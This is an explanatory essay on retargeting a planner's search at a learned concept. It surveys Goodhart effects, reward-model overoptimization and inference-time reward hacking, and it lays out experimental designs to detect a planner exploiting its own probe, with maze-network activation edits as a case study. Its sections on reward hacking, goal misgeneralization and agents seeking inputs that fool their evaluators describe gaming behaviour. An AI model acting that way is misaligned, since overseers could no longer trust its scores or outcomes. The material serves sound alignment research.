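# Testing whether a planner exploits its own concepts: experimental designs and what they can show

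## Pointing a search at a learned concept, and why it might go wrong

Retargeting the search is a proposal for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. The alignment researcher John Wentworth published it in 2022. It is based on a guess that training may give a capable enough neural network both a process that compares plans and a large stock of concepts about the world, some of which match human ones. If so, engineers could find the planning process and the concept they care about, then connect the two. They would not have to write out a definition of the goal, because the network would already have learned one.

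A network's concept of a diamond is shaped only by its training data. A strong search considers plans well outside that data, and some of them may strongly activate the diamond concept while producing no diamonds. Alignment researchers have mostly argued about this problem using thought experiments, but parts of it can be tested in small networks, and most of the arguments imply predictions about the results.

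### An agent that maximizes diamonds

Suppose a company builds an agent to produce as many diamonds as possible. To plan, the agent has to predict what will happen if it buys a mine, squeezes carbon in a press, or does nothing. The part of the system that makes these predictions is its *world model*. Programmers can write a world model for chess by hand because the rules are short. Nobody can do that for mining, so the agent has to learn its world model from data, and the learned model will contain mistakes.

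An *internal search* is a process inside the trained network that compares possible plans before the agent acts. An agent whose network lacks one might still head for the nearest mineshaft out of something like habit, and from the outside this could look much the same as planning. Engineers can also put a search around a network, using an ordinary program that generates thousands of plans, runs each through the learned world model and keeps the best.

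A neural network computes by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. If a pattern in those numbers appears when a scene contains diamonds and not otherwise, that pattern is the network's *concept representation* of a diamond. To detect this pattern, researchers record the activations on many scenes, label each scene by whether it contains diamonds, and train a small classifier or regressor, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the activations. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the activations.

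A probe returns a number that a search can maximize. The agent runs each plan through its world model, applies the probe to the predicted result, and picks the plan with the highest reading, or concept score. The true outcome is how many diamonds exist after the agent carries out the plan. The concept score and the true outcome can differ because the world model predicted wrongly, the probe misread the concept, or the concept itself covers things that are not diamonds.

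### Wentworth's proposal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth complained that alignment researchers kept proposing complicated schemes and then remarking that good interpretability tools (tools for working out what a network is computing) would improve them. He argued that tools that good would make the schemes unnecessary. Researchers could identify the AI's internal concept for whatever it should aim at, identify its internal search, and then rewire the search or set its input so that it aims at the concept. Researchers have since done something similar to the last step on a small scale, shifting the goal of a small maze-solving network by editing its activations.

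The plan needs two assumptions. The first is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of mind, including human ones, end up with roughly the same high-level concepts. The less this holds, the harder the target is to express. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) illustrates this with an example borrowed from Plato. Suppose an AI has no concept of a human but does have "feathers" and "bipedal". An engineer could ask it to preserve at least one featherless biped, but a plucked chicken would satisfy the request. The engineer would then add "not a chicken", and so on. Without shared concepts, the specification gets longer, and each omission can let the AI satisfy it without doing what the engineer intended.

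The other assumption is that training really does produce a general-purpose internal search, one that will accept a new goal.

Wentworth claimed that retargeting would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its designers chose, because the designers would set the goal directly. It would not solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing a good goal. He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expected that engineers would have to build the target out of the AI's own concepts rather than find it ready-made, and repeat the retargeting during training while the search was still forming.

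A few researchers are still pursuing this proposal. Retargeting is the last step of the path Wentworth hoped for in *The Plan* (2023), and in *The Plan* (2025) he and David Lorell planned to keep working on the underlying theory of abstraction until very late. *Natural abstractions*, an overview of that research area, estimates that between one and ten people work in it full-time.

### Is there a search to retarget?

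Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, agreed in a comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the idea was a useful baseline, but he doubted that the systems that matter would contain a retargetable search. He called the assumption that they would a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Search also takes a lot of compute. A network limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then the result depends mostly on how those candidates were generated. Changing the criterion for picking among them may not change the result much.

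Wentworth thought Shah was picturing guess-and-check, but practical search algorithms do better than that. A*, a standard method for finding routes, decides where to look next using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far each option is from the goal. One general way to produce a heuristic is to drop some of the constraints and solve the easier problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a rough guide to the length of the real route wherever the exit is. On this view, heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so they would still work if the goal changed.

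In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), he defined a general-purpose search as anything that takes in a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. Such a process can call itself to solve subproblems. For example, it can plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by planning one route to Sacramento and another from there to Seattle. He argued that training tends to favor compact solutions, and that one reusable search is more compact than a separate trick for every problem. In the comments, Ivan Vendrov disputed the point about compactness. If training left most of a network's parameters free, Vendrov argued, engineers should be able to shrink large language models ten- or a hundredfold, but in practice they managed about twofold before performance dropped badly. But Vendrov found the point about general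 recipes for heuristics persuasive, and moved substantially toward expecting searches of this kind.

Shah asked which of two designs Wentworth had in mind. If the whole network is one search with one fixed goal, training should fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. If the search is a subroutine, another part of the network determines its inputs, and the alignment problem is in that part. Wentworth meant something like the subroutine, and wanted to retarget only the outermost call, so that the search could still set its own subgoals. Shah agreed that a trained network could have this structure and saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, though he was unsure where the concepts would be located. He still expected real systems to rely on habits tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

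Mark Xu gave an example of this drawback in the same thread. The chess program Stockfish guides its search with heuristics that estimate who is winning. If it were instead asked to maximize the number of pawns it ever has, neither those heuristics nor its tables of solved endgames would help.

This matters for experiments as well as for the proposal. A retargeted search that has lost its heuristics is weak and may never find the plans that exploit errors in the concept. A good result from such a network would therefore be poor evidence that the concept is safe to optimize.

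### What strong search does to an imperfect score

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and a search picks the highest-scoring of n plans. The winner tends to have both a high true value and an error in its favor, and the expected size of that error grows with n. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. If values and errors are independent and follow normal distributions of equal spread, the winner's true value is on average half its score (measuring both from the average plan), so more search still finds better plans, though not as good as their scores suggest. If errors are instead rare but enormous, the top scores come almost entirely from error, and more search eventually pulls the winner's true value back toward that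 of a plan picked at random. It can fall even lower if the plans with those errors also use up resources.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in several essays in 2022 that the curse is strongest when an agent searches all possible plans for the one with the highest evaluation. Such an agent looks for inputs that fool its evaluator, whatever the evaluator is supposed to measure. In his parable, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the boy cares only about how his mental model of her would rate his plans. At first he works hard. Then he discovers that the model overrates time spent near the gym teacher, whom his mother has a crush on. Much later, he discovers that some meaningless scribbles on a blackboard raise the model's rating from eight or nine to ten million.

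Turner applied this to diamonds, generously assuming that the AI has a human-like concept of a diamond and rates a plan higher the more strongly the predicted future activates that concept. The winning plan would then lead to objects that activate the concept more strongly than diamonds do. This setup is very close to a retargeted search, at least if the search is thorough and maximizes the activation itself. If the claim is right, a planner's concept score should keep rising as it searches harder through a rich space of plans, while the number of diamonds falls. A planner that searched very hard and kept producing more diamonds would be evidence against the claim.

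The other boy in the parable simply cares about working hard. In Turner's account, an agent values something when that thing influences which plans it considers and which it chooses, without the agent trying to maximize a rating. An agent that values diamonds in this sense considers a few plans, improves them, and takes one that it predicts will produce more diamonds. It can also predict that searching for plans that trick its own diamond concept would yield few diamonds, so it has no reason to search for them. This too can be tested, since such an agent should not get worse at producing diamonds as its planning improves. But building one is difficult, because "values diamonds" is much harder to turn into code than "maximizes this probe".

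Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning brain-like AI, reached a related conclusion by another route. His plan would find the activations that go with a concept such as "human flourishing" and edit the AI so that thoughts involving them score very highly. Byrnes thought the AI would not then just delude itself that flourishing was everywhere, because it would score self-deception with its current values, as it would any other plan. Someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain is about to blow it up does not arrange to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. Similarly, an agent that values diamonds would foresee that deceiving itself would leave it contented but without diamonds, and would reject that plan. One could test this by giving such a planner a world model that predicts consequences correctly and an action that corrupts its own diamond detector. If it took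 the action, Byrnes would be wrong about that planner.

Scoring plans by current values rules out plans that would corrupt the concept later, but not plans that the concept already misjudges. If the agent's present concept responds more strongly to a certain cut of glass than to diamonds, a plan to build a glass factory gets a high score even if the agent never deceives itself. Turner said explicitly that his argument was about errors of this sort and did not depend on the agent tampering with its evaluator, so he and Byrnes could both be right.

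Byrnes conceded that if engineers identify "human flourishing" by noting what activates in the AI when a character in a video says the words, they may have found the concept of a person saying those words. He proposed further interpretability work to catch such mistakes. He also conceded that even the right concept is a loose bundle of associations that may stop fitting together as the AI learns more, and he had no remedy for that beyond hope.

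He also made the most direct objection to Turner's distinction. A programmer who wants diamonds may get an agent that sincerely values diamonds as the agent understands them. Where their understandings differ, the agent will find what it sees as a clever new way to make diamonds and the programmer sees as an exploit. This is the same error as before, except that the programmer is no longer involved. Turner later attributed much of the disagreement to his own unclear writing, and he accepted that an agent with values can blunder. For example, a boy who wants to work harder might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain. Turner argued that such mistakes should stay uncommon because the boy isn't searching for them.

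Whether they do stay uncommon depends on how often an ordinary, well-meant search runs into the concept's errors, and on how quickly that rate climbs as the search gets stronger. Neither thought experiment gives a number for these. Testing whether stronger search on a system's own concept makes the true outcome worse requires varying the strength of the search and counting the diamonds by a method that does not rely on the concept. To support Turner's prediction, the count would have to fall as the search gets stronger, because a score that climbs while the count levels off shows only the ordinary optimizer's curse.

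## What an experiment has to measure

*Self-exploitation* occurs when, as a planner searches harder, its own concept score rises while the true outcome gets worse. To look for it, an experimenter runs one planner at several search strengths, for example by letting it compare 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 candidate plans. At each strength, the experimenter records the winning plan's concept score, carries out the plan and counts the diamonds. This gives one curve for the score and one for the true outcome.

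The count has to be an *independent check*, a measurement that doesn't use the concept score or share its sources of error. In a simulated mine, the experimenter can read the number of diamonds from the simulator's record of every object. A second probe on the same network would be a poor substitute, because if the network represents cut glass and diamonds in the same way, both probes will count glass as diamonds.

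A gap between the score and outcome curves is weak evidence of self-exploitation. Suppose the score predicts ten diamonds, the plan yields five, and the same ratio holds at every search strength. Halving the score would close the gap without changing any of the planner's choices, because the plans would keep the same ranking. Self-exploitation requires a turning point, a search strength beyond which the score keeps rising while the true outcome falls. If the outcome falls from the start, the turning point is at zero search.

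An average can hide a turning point if the planner gains new successes while losing old ones. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) therefore carried out the plan after every iteration of the search and counted the problems their planner solved at one iteration but failed at a later one.

The closest published definition comes from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which studies methods that generate several answers and use a score to choose among them. The paper defines the *hacking threshold* as the setting beyond which the score still rises but the true reward drops. It lists four possible shapes for the true-reward curve: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and decline from the start.

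They also state a theorem that the curve turns at most once, under conditions that picking the best of n answers satisfies. The theorem is too strong as stated, because it allows any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers whose scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01 percent, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward is 0.40 for a single answer, 0.60 for the best of 3, about 0.01 for the best of 50, and nearly 1 for the best of 100,000, so the curve turns twice. An experimenter therefore has to try many search strengths, and can't safely extrapolate beyond the strongest one.

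### The reward-model experiments

Curves of this kind became familiar through research on chatbots. Developers train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimize the chatbot to score highly on it. To check whether people prefer the optimized answers, researchers would have to collect human judgments at every level of optimization, which is expensive.

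Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They defined this "gold" model's score as the true outcome. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked both scores. Some runs used best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and others used reinforcement learning, which gradually changes the language model itself. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

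They measured optimization by how far it moved the distribution of answers from the original model's, using KL divergence. For best-of-n, this divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Let d be its square root. They found that the gold score under best-of-n followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores started falling at a larger d.

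Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. An experiment on a planner therefore has to vary search strength within a single method, since 1,000 candidates in one method may involve a very different amount of optimization from 1,000 steps in another.

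Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. In their theory, the optimal KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The KL divergence of best-of-n also grows with the logarithm of n. A better-trained scorer should therefore need many more candidates before the gold score starts to fall, so a test with enough candidates for a crude probe may have too few for a good one.

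The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. It is less regular outside language models. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized imperfect rewards in grid worlds and other small decision problems where they could calculate the true reward exactly. The true reward at full optimization was lower than the best reached along the way in only 19.3% of their experiments, so an experimenter can't assume there will be a turning point, even when the score is known to be wrong.

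The gold-standard design is an imperfect model for testing planners because it treats one network's scores as the truth, so it can't show whether people would like the optimized answers. The gold model and the proxies were also networks of the same family, and Gao and colleagues warned that correlations between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real human feedback. A simulator's count of diamonds is a better check than a gold model's score. The proxies were also separate networks trained to give scores, whereas a retargeted planner would use a concept that its own network learned for other purposes.

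### Why the true outcome can fall

Ordinary noise in the score can't produce a turning point. Suppose each plan has a true value t and a score t + e, where t and e are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the equal-spread case of the optimizer's curse, in which the winner's true value is on average half its score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of n plans has an expected score of √2 × m, where m is the expected largest of n standard normal draws. For n = 100, m is 2.51, the expected score is 3.55 and the expected true value is 1.77. Both expected values keep rising as n grows.

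Gao and colleagues give the general formula, in which the real share of the score is the variance of the true values divided by the combined variance of true values and errors. It implies that normally distributed errors can slow the gold score's rise but can't reverse it. Their gold scores did fall, so such errors can't be the full explanation, and they attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

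Now suppose one plan in 1,000 is a trap, with a score of 10 and a true value of 0. An ordinary plan would have to score seven standard deviations above average to beat it, so the search almost always picks a trap if it draws one. The chance of drawing n plans without a trap is 0.999^n. The expected true value of the winner is that chance times the expected true value of the top-scoring ordinary plan. For n = 100 this is 0.905 × 1.77 = 1.60.

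| Plans compared | Score, no traps | True value, no traps | Chance of drawing no trap | Score, with traps | True value, with traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.990 | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.905 | 4.16 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.368 | 8.01 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00005 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

With traps, the true value peaks at around 130 plans. A test that stopped at 100 plans would have shown the score and the true value rising together, and the planner would have passed. At 10,000 plans, the planner does no better than picking a plan at random.

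Checking the score on a random sample of plans wouldn't help much either. The traps lower the correlation between score and true value only from 0.71 to 0.69, and a sample of 100 plans usually contains no traps. This is also the wrong correlation to measure. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied planners that give each candidate a weight that grows exponentially with its score, so that harder search shifts weight toward the highest-scoring plans. They proved that, as search gets harder, the expected true value rises if and only if score and true value are positively correlated under the current weights. Nearly all the weight is on ordinary plans when search is gentle, but when search is hard, the correlation depends mainly on how good ordinary plans compare with traps, which have higher scores and lower true value.

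The traps are a simple case of a heavy tail, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that limiting the KL divergence does not fix the problem when the errors are heavy-tailed. It also finds that with lighter-tailed errors the true value can still grow without limit, so an imperfect score does not always ruin the outcome.

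Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved that under certain conditions an agent pursuing a fixed objective causes a catastrophe if it is capable enough, while simple or random behavior is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to good outcomes. Under those conditions, someone who tested only a weak planner would wrongly conclude that a strong one is safe.

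The true reward can also fall without rare traps, and Karwowski and colleagues used geometry to explain the falls in their experiments. They describe each policy, a rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in which value increases. Optimizing the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can only move along that side in the direction that raises the proxy most, which may lower the true reward.

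### Models that rank plans differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitability formally, without mentioning search. The definition assumes a fixed reward and a fixed set of policies. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A learned world model is *exploitable* if the set contains two policies, A and B, such that A has the higher value in the real environment and B has the higher value in the model. An agent that trusted the model would prefer B, the worse policy.

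The main theorem concerns sets that contain some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or either the model or the environment gives every policy the same value. If the direction of fastest improvement at some policy differs between the model and the environment, some small adjustment raises the policy's value in one and lowers it in the other. Small steps forward and backward along that adjustment give two policies that the model and the environment rank in opposite orders. If the directions match everywhere, the rankings must be identical. The same argument covers errors in the reward, such as those caused by a probe misreading a concept.

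The result for finite sets of policies is weaker. Joar Skalse and colleagues had already shown that if only the reward is wrong, then under a mild condition every finite set allows some imperfect reward that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for instance by treating two policies as tied when one is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this guarantee does not extend to imperfect world models. The counterexample has three policies in a world with two states. One policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and the value of the third is always in between, whatever the transitions. Every world model therefore ranks them identically, and none is exploitable. The example shows that a finite set may have no harmless model that ranks its policies differently, but it does not show that finite sets must contain exploits. The main theorem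 does not apply directly to a planner that compares 1,000 fixed plans, because those plans are a finite set.

Even when an exploitable pair exists, a given planner may never encounter it. In the example with normal errors, the score misorders a quarter of randomly drawn pairs of plans, yet more search always improves the true outcome. Adding the traps raises the share of misordered pairs only to 25.05%, but the outcome at 10,000 plans collapses. The damage depends on which pairs are reversed and whether the search reaches them.

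Reversals also vary in size. The theorem guarantees exploitable pairs even among policies within a tiny margin of the best one in reality, but a planner that picks the wrong member of such a pair loses no more than that margin. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety problem, and includes a version of the definition that ignores reversals smaller than a chosen size ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal larger than ε is possible when the planner looks ahead fewer than √(ε/δ) steps, where δ is the model's largest error in predicting the result of any single action. With δ = 0.01 and a lookahead of 10 steps, this rules out reversals larger than 1, when the highest possible value is 10. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the limit rises to 100, which is also the highest possible value, so no reversals are ruled out.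 For a learned network, δ is hard to know because it depends on the worst prediction anywhere, so one has to run the planner to find out whether it exploits its model.

### Tracing a fall to its cause

If the diamond count falls as the search gets stronger, the cause may be something other than the concept. Errors can arise in the encoder, which turns a scene into activations; the dynamics, which predict how those activations will change; the probe, which reads the concept from the prediction; or the planner, which chooses a plan. An experimenter can test each component by replacing it and keeping the other three fixed.

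In the *perfect-scorer control*, the experimenter runs the same planner at the same search strengths but gives it the true outcome to maximize. Harder search can hurt even then. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead might grab the nearest diamonds and bring down the roof of the mine, and searching harder would make it do this more reliably. Bakshi and Bose found that harder search worsened results even with a perfect scorer on one simulated robot, a one-legged hopper. The fair measure of exploitation is therefore how much worse the planner does with its concept score than with the perfect one.

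The same control can show that a search is too weak, for instance because retargeting removed its heuristics. If the planner finds few diamonds even when maximizing the real number of diamonds, its failure to exploit the concept shows very little.

To test the dynamics, the experimenter can give the planner the real simulator in place of its learned predictions. If the diamond count stops falling, the learned dynamics were at least part of the cause. A method that needs less simulation is to carry out only the winning plan, encode the scene it leads to, and apply the probe. If the reading is much lower than predicted, the dynamics were wrong. If it is still high and there are no diamonds, the encoder or the probe is wrong. Tian and colleagues used retraining to isolate a more specific error, wrong position labels in the data for one task. They retrained the world model on corrected labels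 and, as a control, repeated the retraining with the original labels, so that extra training alone could not explain the improvement.

To test whether the encoder or the probe is at fault, the experimenter can collect the scenes that fooled the planner, label them correctly and train a new probe on their activations. If the new probe can tell glass from diamonds, the activations contained the information and the old probe missed it. If a range of probes all fail, the encoder probably lost the information. In a simulator, the experimenter can also bypass the encoder by training a scorer on the exact positions of objects. Bakshi and Bose compared such a scorer with one that used camera images. Even if the new probe succeeds on these scenes, the planner may find different mistakes when it searches against that probe.

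A random-direction target tests whether the fall in the diamond count is specific to the diamond probe. The experimenter replaces the probe's weights with random numbers, scaled to the same overall size, and searches just as hard. Maximizing a random combination of activations should not produce diamonds, but it may push the network into strange states and disrupt the agent's behavior. If the diamond count falls as fast for several random directions as for the diamond probe, the cause may be strong optimization of any activation rather than a flaw in the diamond concept.

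Replacing one part at a time can still mislead when two errors depend on each other. Suppose the learned dynamics sometimes predict a scene that could never occur, and the probe detects diamonds in it. Switching to the real simulator would fix the problem, and so would a better probe, so in either test alone, the replaced part would seem to be the only cause. To detect the interaction, the experimenter has to run all four combinations of learned or real dynamics with the original or better probe.

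## Editing the goal of a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first demonstrations that researchers can move a trained network's target by editing its activations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to steer a simulated mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Mini and colleagues found activations that tracked the cheese, and when they changed one of them, the mouse often walked to a square they had chosen. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had argued that thorough search finds inputs that fool its evaluator. The experiment doesn't test that argument, but a modified version could.

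The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns probabilities to moving in each of the four directions and to staying put. It has no memory, so it computes each move from the current picture alone. Langosco and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

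When the cheese is outside the top-right region, the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and heads for that region in others. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a network still acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes containing a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

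### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the 32,768 activations form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 by 16 numbers each. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a part of the maze. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a blog post by the same team, credits Peli Grietzer with finding the first useful channel by flicking through them. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere, and the positive values moved with the cheese. The team looked through the rest and found eleven channels that tracked the cheese.

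A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To check whether the eleven channels affect its behavior, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced those channels' activations with the ones from a second maze. If the channels matter only because they encode the cheese's location, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place, and 40% of the time when it was not. The channels therefore affect behavior largely, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

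Another measurement gave weaker support. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping the eleven cheese channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the second maze had its cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For eleven other random channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The team conceded that the difference for the cheese channels was somewhat smaller than they would expect if those channels depended only on the cheese. They also noted that the average could reflect either many trivial changes or a few large ones at important squares.

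### Moving the target

To redirect the mouse, the experimenter picks a square in the maze, finds the matching position in channel 55, and sets that one activation to +5.5. The rest of the network then runs as usual. The mouse often walks to the chosen square and ignores the real cheese. The researchers chose 5.5 by hand after trying a range of values on a single maze.

The edit works much better for some squares than for others. In a comment under the blog post, one of the researchers guessed, without running the statistics, that changing about eleven activations would draw the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%.

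For the paper, the team measured this more carefully with the *normalized path probability*. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. If the path takes t moves, and the network gives them probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the normalized path probability is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

A square's score is the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path to it. For four moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the product is 0.146 and its fourth root is 0.62. Without the root, distant squares would score low just because their paths have more moves.

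The researchers removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and made a heatmap of how well the edit worked at each one. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels with a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

These numbers are not success rates. If the path to a square takes 20 moves and has a normalized probability of 0.647, the mouse has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of walking there without a pause or wrong turn. At 0.695, the chance is about 1 in 1,400. The mouse reaches the square more often than this because it can still arrive after wasted moves, but the measure doesn't show how much more often. It is better for comparing edits than for judging whether any of them controls the mouse reliably.

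Squares far from the route between the start and the top-right corner were the hardest to target, although editing helped at every distance. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues took this as a sign that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. The crudeness of the edit may also partly explain the difference. According to the blog post, cheese in the middle of the picture can affect 100 of the 256 activations in a channel at this layer, whereas the edit changes one.

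### Why this is not a test of exploitation

The maze experiment has an independent check, because the simulator records where the mouse goes, but nothing in the setup searches for routes or maze arrangements that would raise the value in channel 55. The researchers wrote a high value into that channel directly and optimized only the size of the edit, by hand.

Neither the edit's successes nor its failures are cases of exploitation, in which a planner finds something that scores higher as cheese than cheese does. When the mouse walks to an empty square, the edit has done what the experimenter intended. When the mouse ignores the edit and heads for the corner, the edit was too weak or some other influence on the network was stronger. The heatmaps measure how far researchers can move a goal, which doesn't show whether optimizing that goal would be disastrous.

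It is also unclear whether this network contains a search that could be retargeted. Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used three distances to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese, with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the model accounted for the number of steps. A planner that had worked out the full route would have little use for this distance. The result is consistent with a network that responds to cheese when it is visibly close, but a limited search that uses straight-line distance as a heuristic could also produce it.

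### A belief about cheese or a goal of reaching it

A commenter on the blog post suggested that editing channel 55 might change the network's representation of where the cheese is, rather than its goal. Similarly, telling someone who loves cheese that there is some in the kitchen changes their belief about where to find it, but not their taste for it. Channel 55 seems to change when the cheese moves, as a representation of the cheese's location should. If the commenter is right, it would be a mistake to call the channel part of the network's motivation.

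Another of the team's experiments supports this reading. The researchers ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. In many mazes it behaved just as it did when the cheese was absent, as if the edit had hidden the cheese. Adding the vector had little effect, which makes sense if the network could already detect the cheese well. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behavior, so hiding the cheese can't be the whole explanation. Using random numbers of similar size instead of the vector made the mouse's behavior somewhat incoherent, so the effect was specific to the cheese vector.

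Grietzer replied that the channels encoding the cheese's location seem to start different computations, each encouraging the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, affects behavior only in certain parts of the maze. Another member of the team argued that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse toward a location that normally contains cheese, and a channel that marks that location is one piece of it.

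The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give anyone control over a more capable agent. We can easily guess what a mouse will do if it believes there is cheese in the corner, the commenter argued, but it is much harder to find a false belief that would reliably make a sophisticated planner put the red balls in the blue basket. The team member agreed, and added that retargeting the search of a very advanced AI did not seem very practical anyway. For the team member, the project's main attraction was what it could reveal about how training produces motivations.

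The difference between changing a network's goal and planting a false belief matters for Wentworth's proposal, because retargeting is supposed to change the goal and leave the world model accurate. A planted false belief leaves the goal unchanged but makes the world model inaccurate, and a capable agent might discover the error.

Experiments on the original network can't show whether an edit creates a belief about where the cheese is or sets a destination. Training rewarded the network only for reaching cheese, so "there is cheese at this square" and "go to this square" always called for the same moves. Training a network to fetch cheese in mazes with white walls and avoid it in mazes with black walls could separate the two. If an edit creates a belief that there is cheese at a square, the mouse should approach that square when the walls are white and avoid it when they are black. If the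 edit sets a destination, the mouse should approach the square in both kinds of maze.

Researchers can also try to read an agent's beliefs and compare them with its actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with a language model that moved through a grid toward a goal square. They trained probes to reconstruct a map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, from the model's activations. The maps were coarse, but the agent's actions were broadly consistent with them. If such an agent walks to an empty square and its reconstructed map shows the goal there, a mistaken belief is the likely cause. If the map shows the goal somewhere else, the agent may have another goal or may have navigated badly. This method would be harder to apply to the edited mouse, because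 a probe that reads the cheese channels would show cheese wherever the experimenter's edit had placed it.

### Where the misdirection arises

The cheese channels track the cheese even when it is far from the corner, so the network's tendency to go to the wrong place probably arises later in the computation. Follow-up work on the same network traced part of this tendency to the last convolutional layer, where several channels act as signals to move in a particular direction. When the activations in channel 121 are high, the mouse nearly always goes up. If the cheese is in the top-right region, as in training, high activations almost always occur where up is the way to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often points toward the corner, and the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time when the activations are high. In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting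 channel 121 to zero increased how often the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

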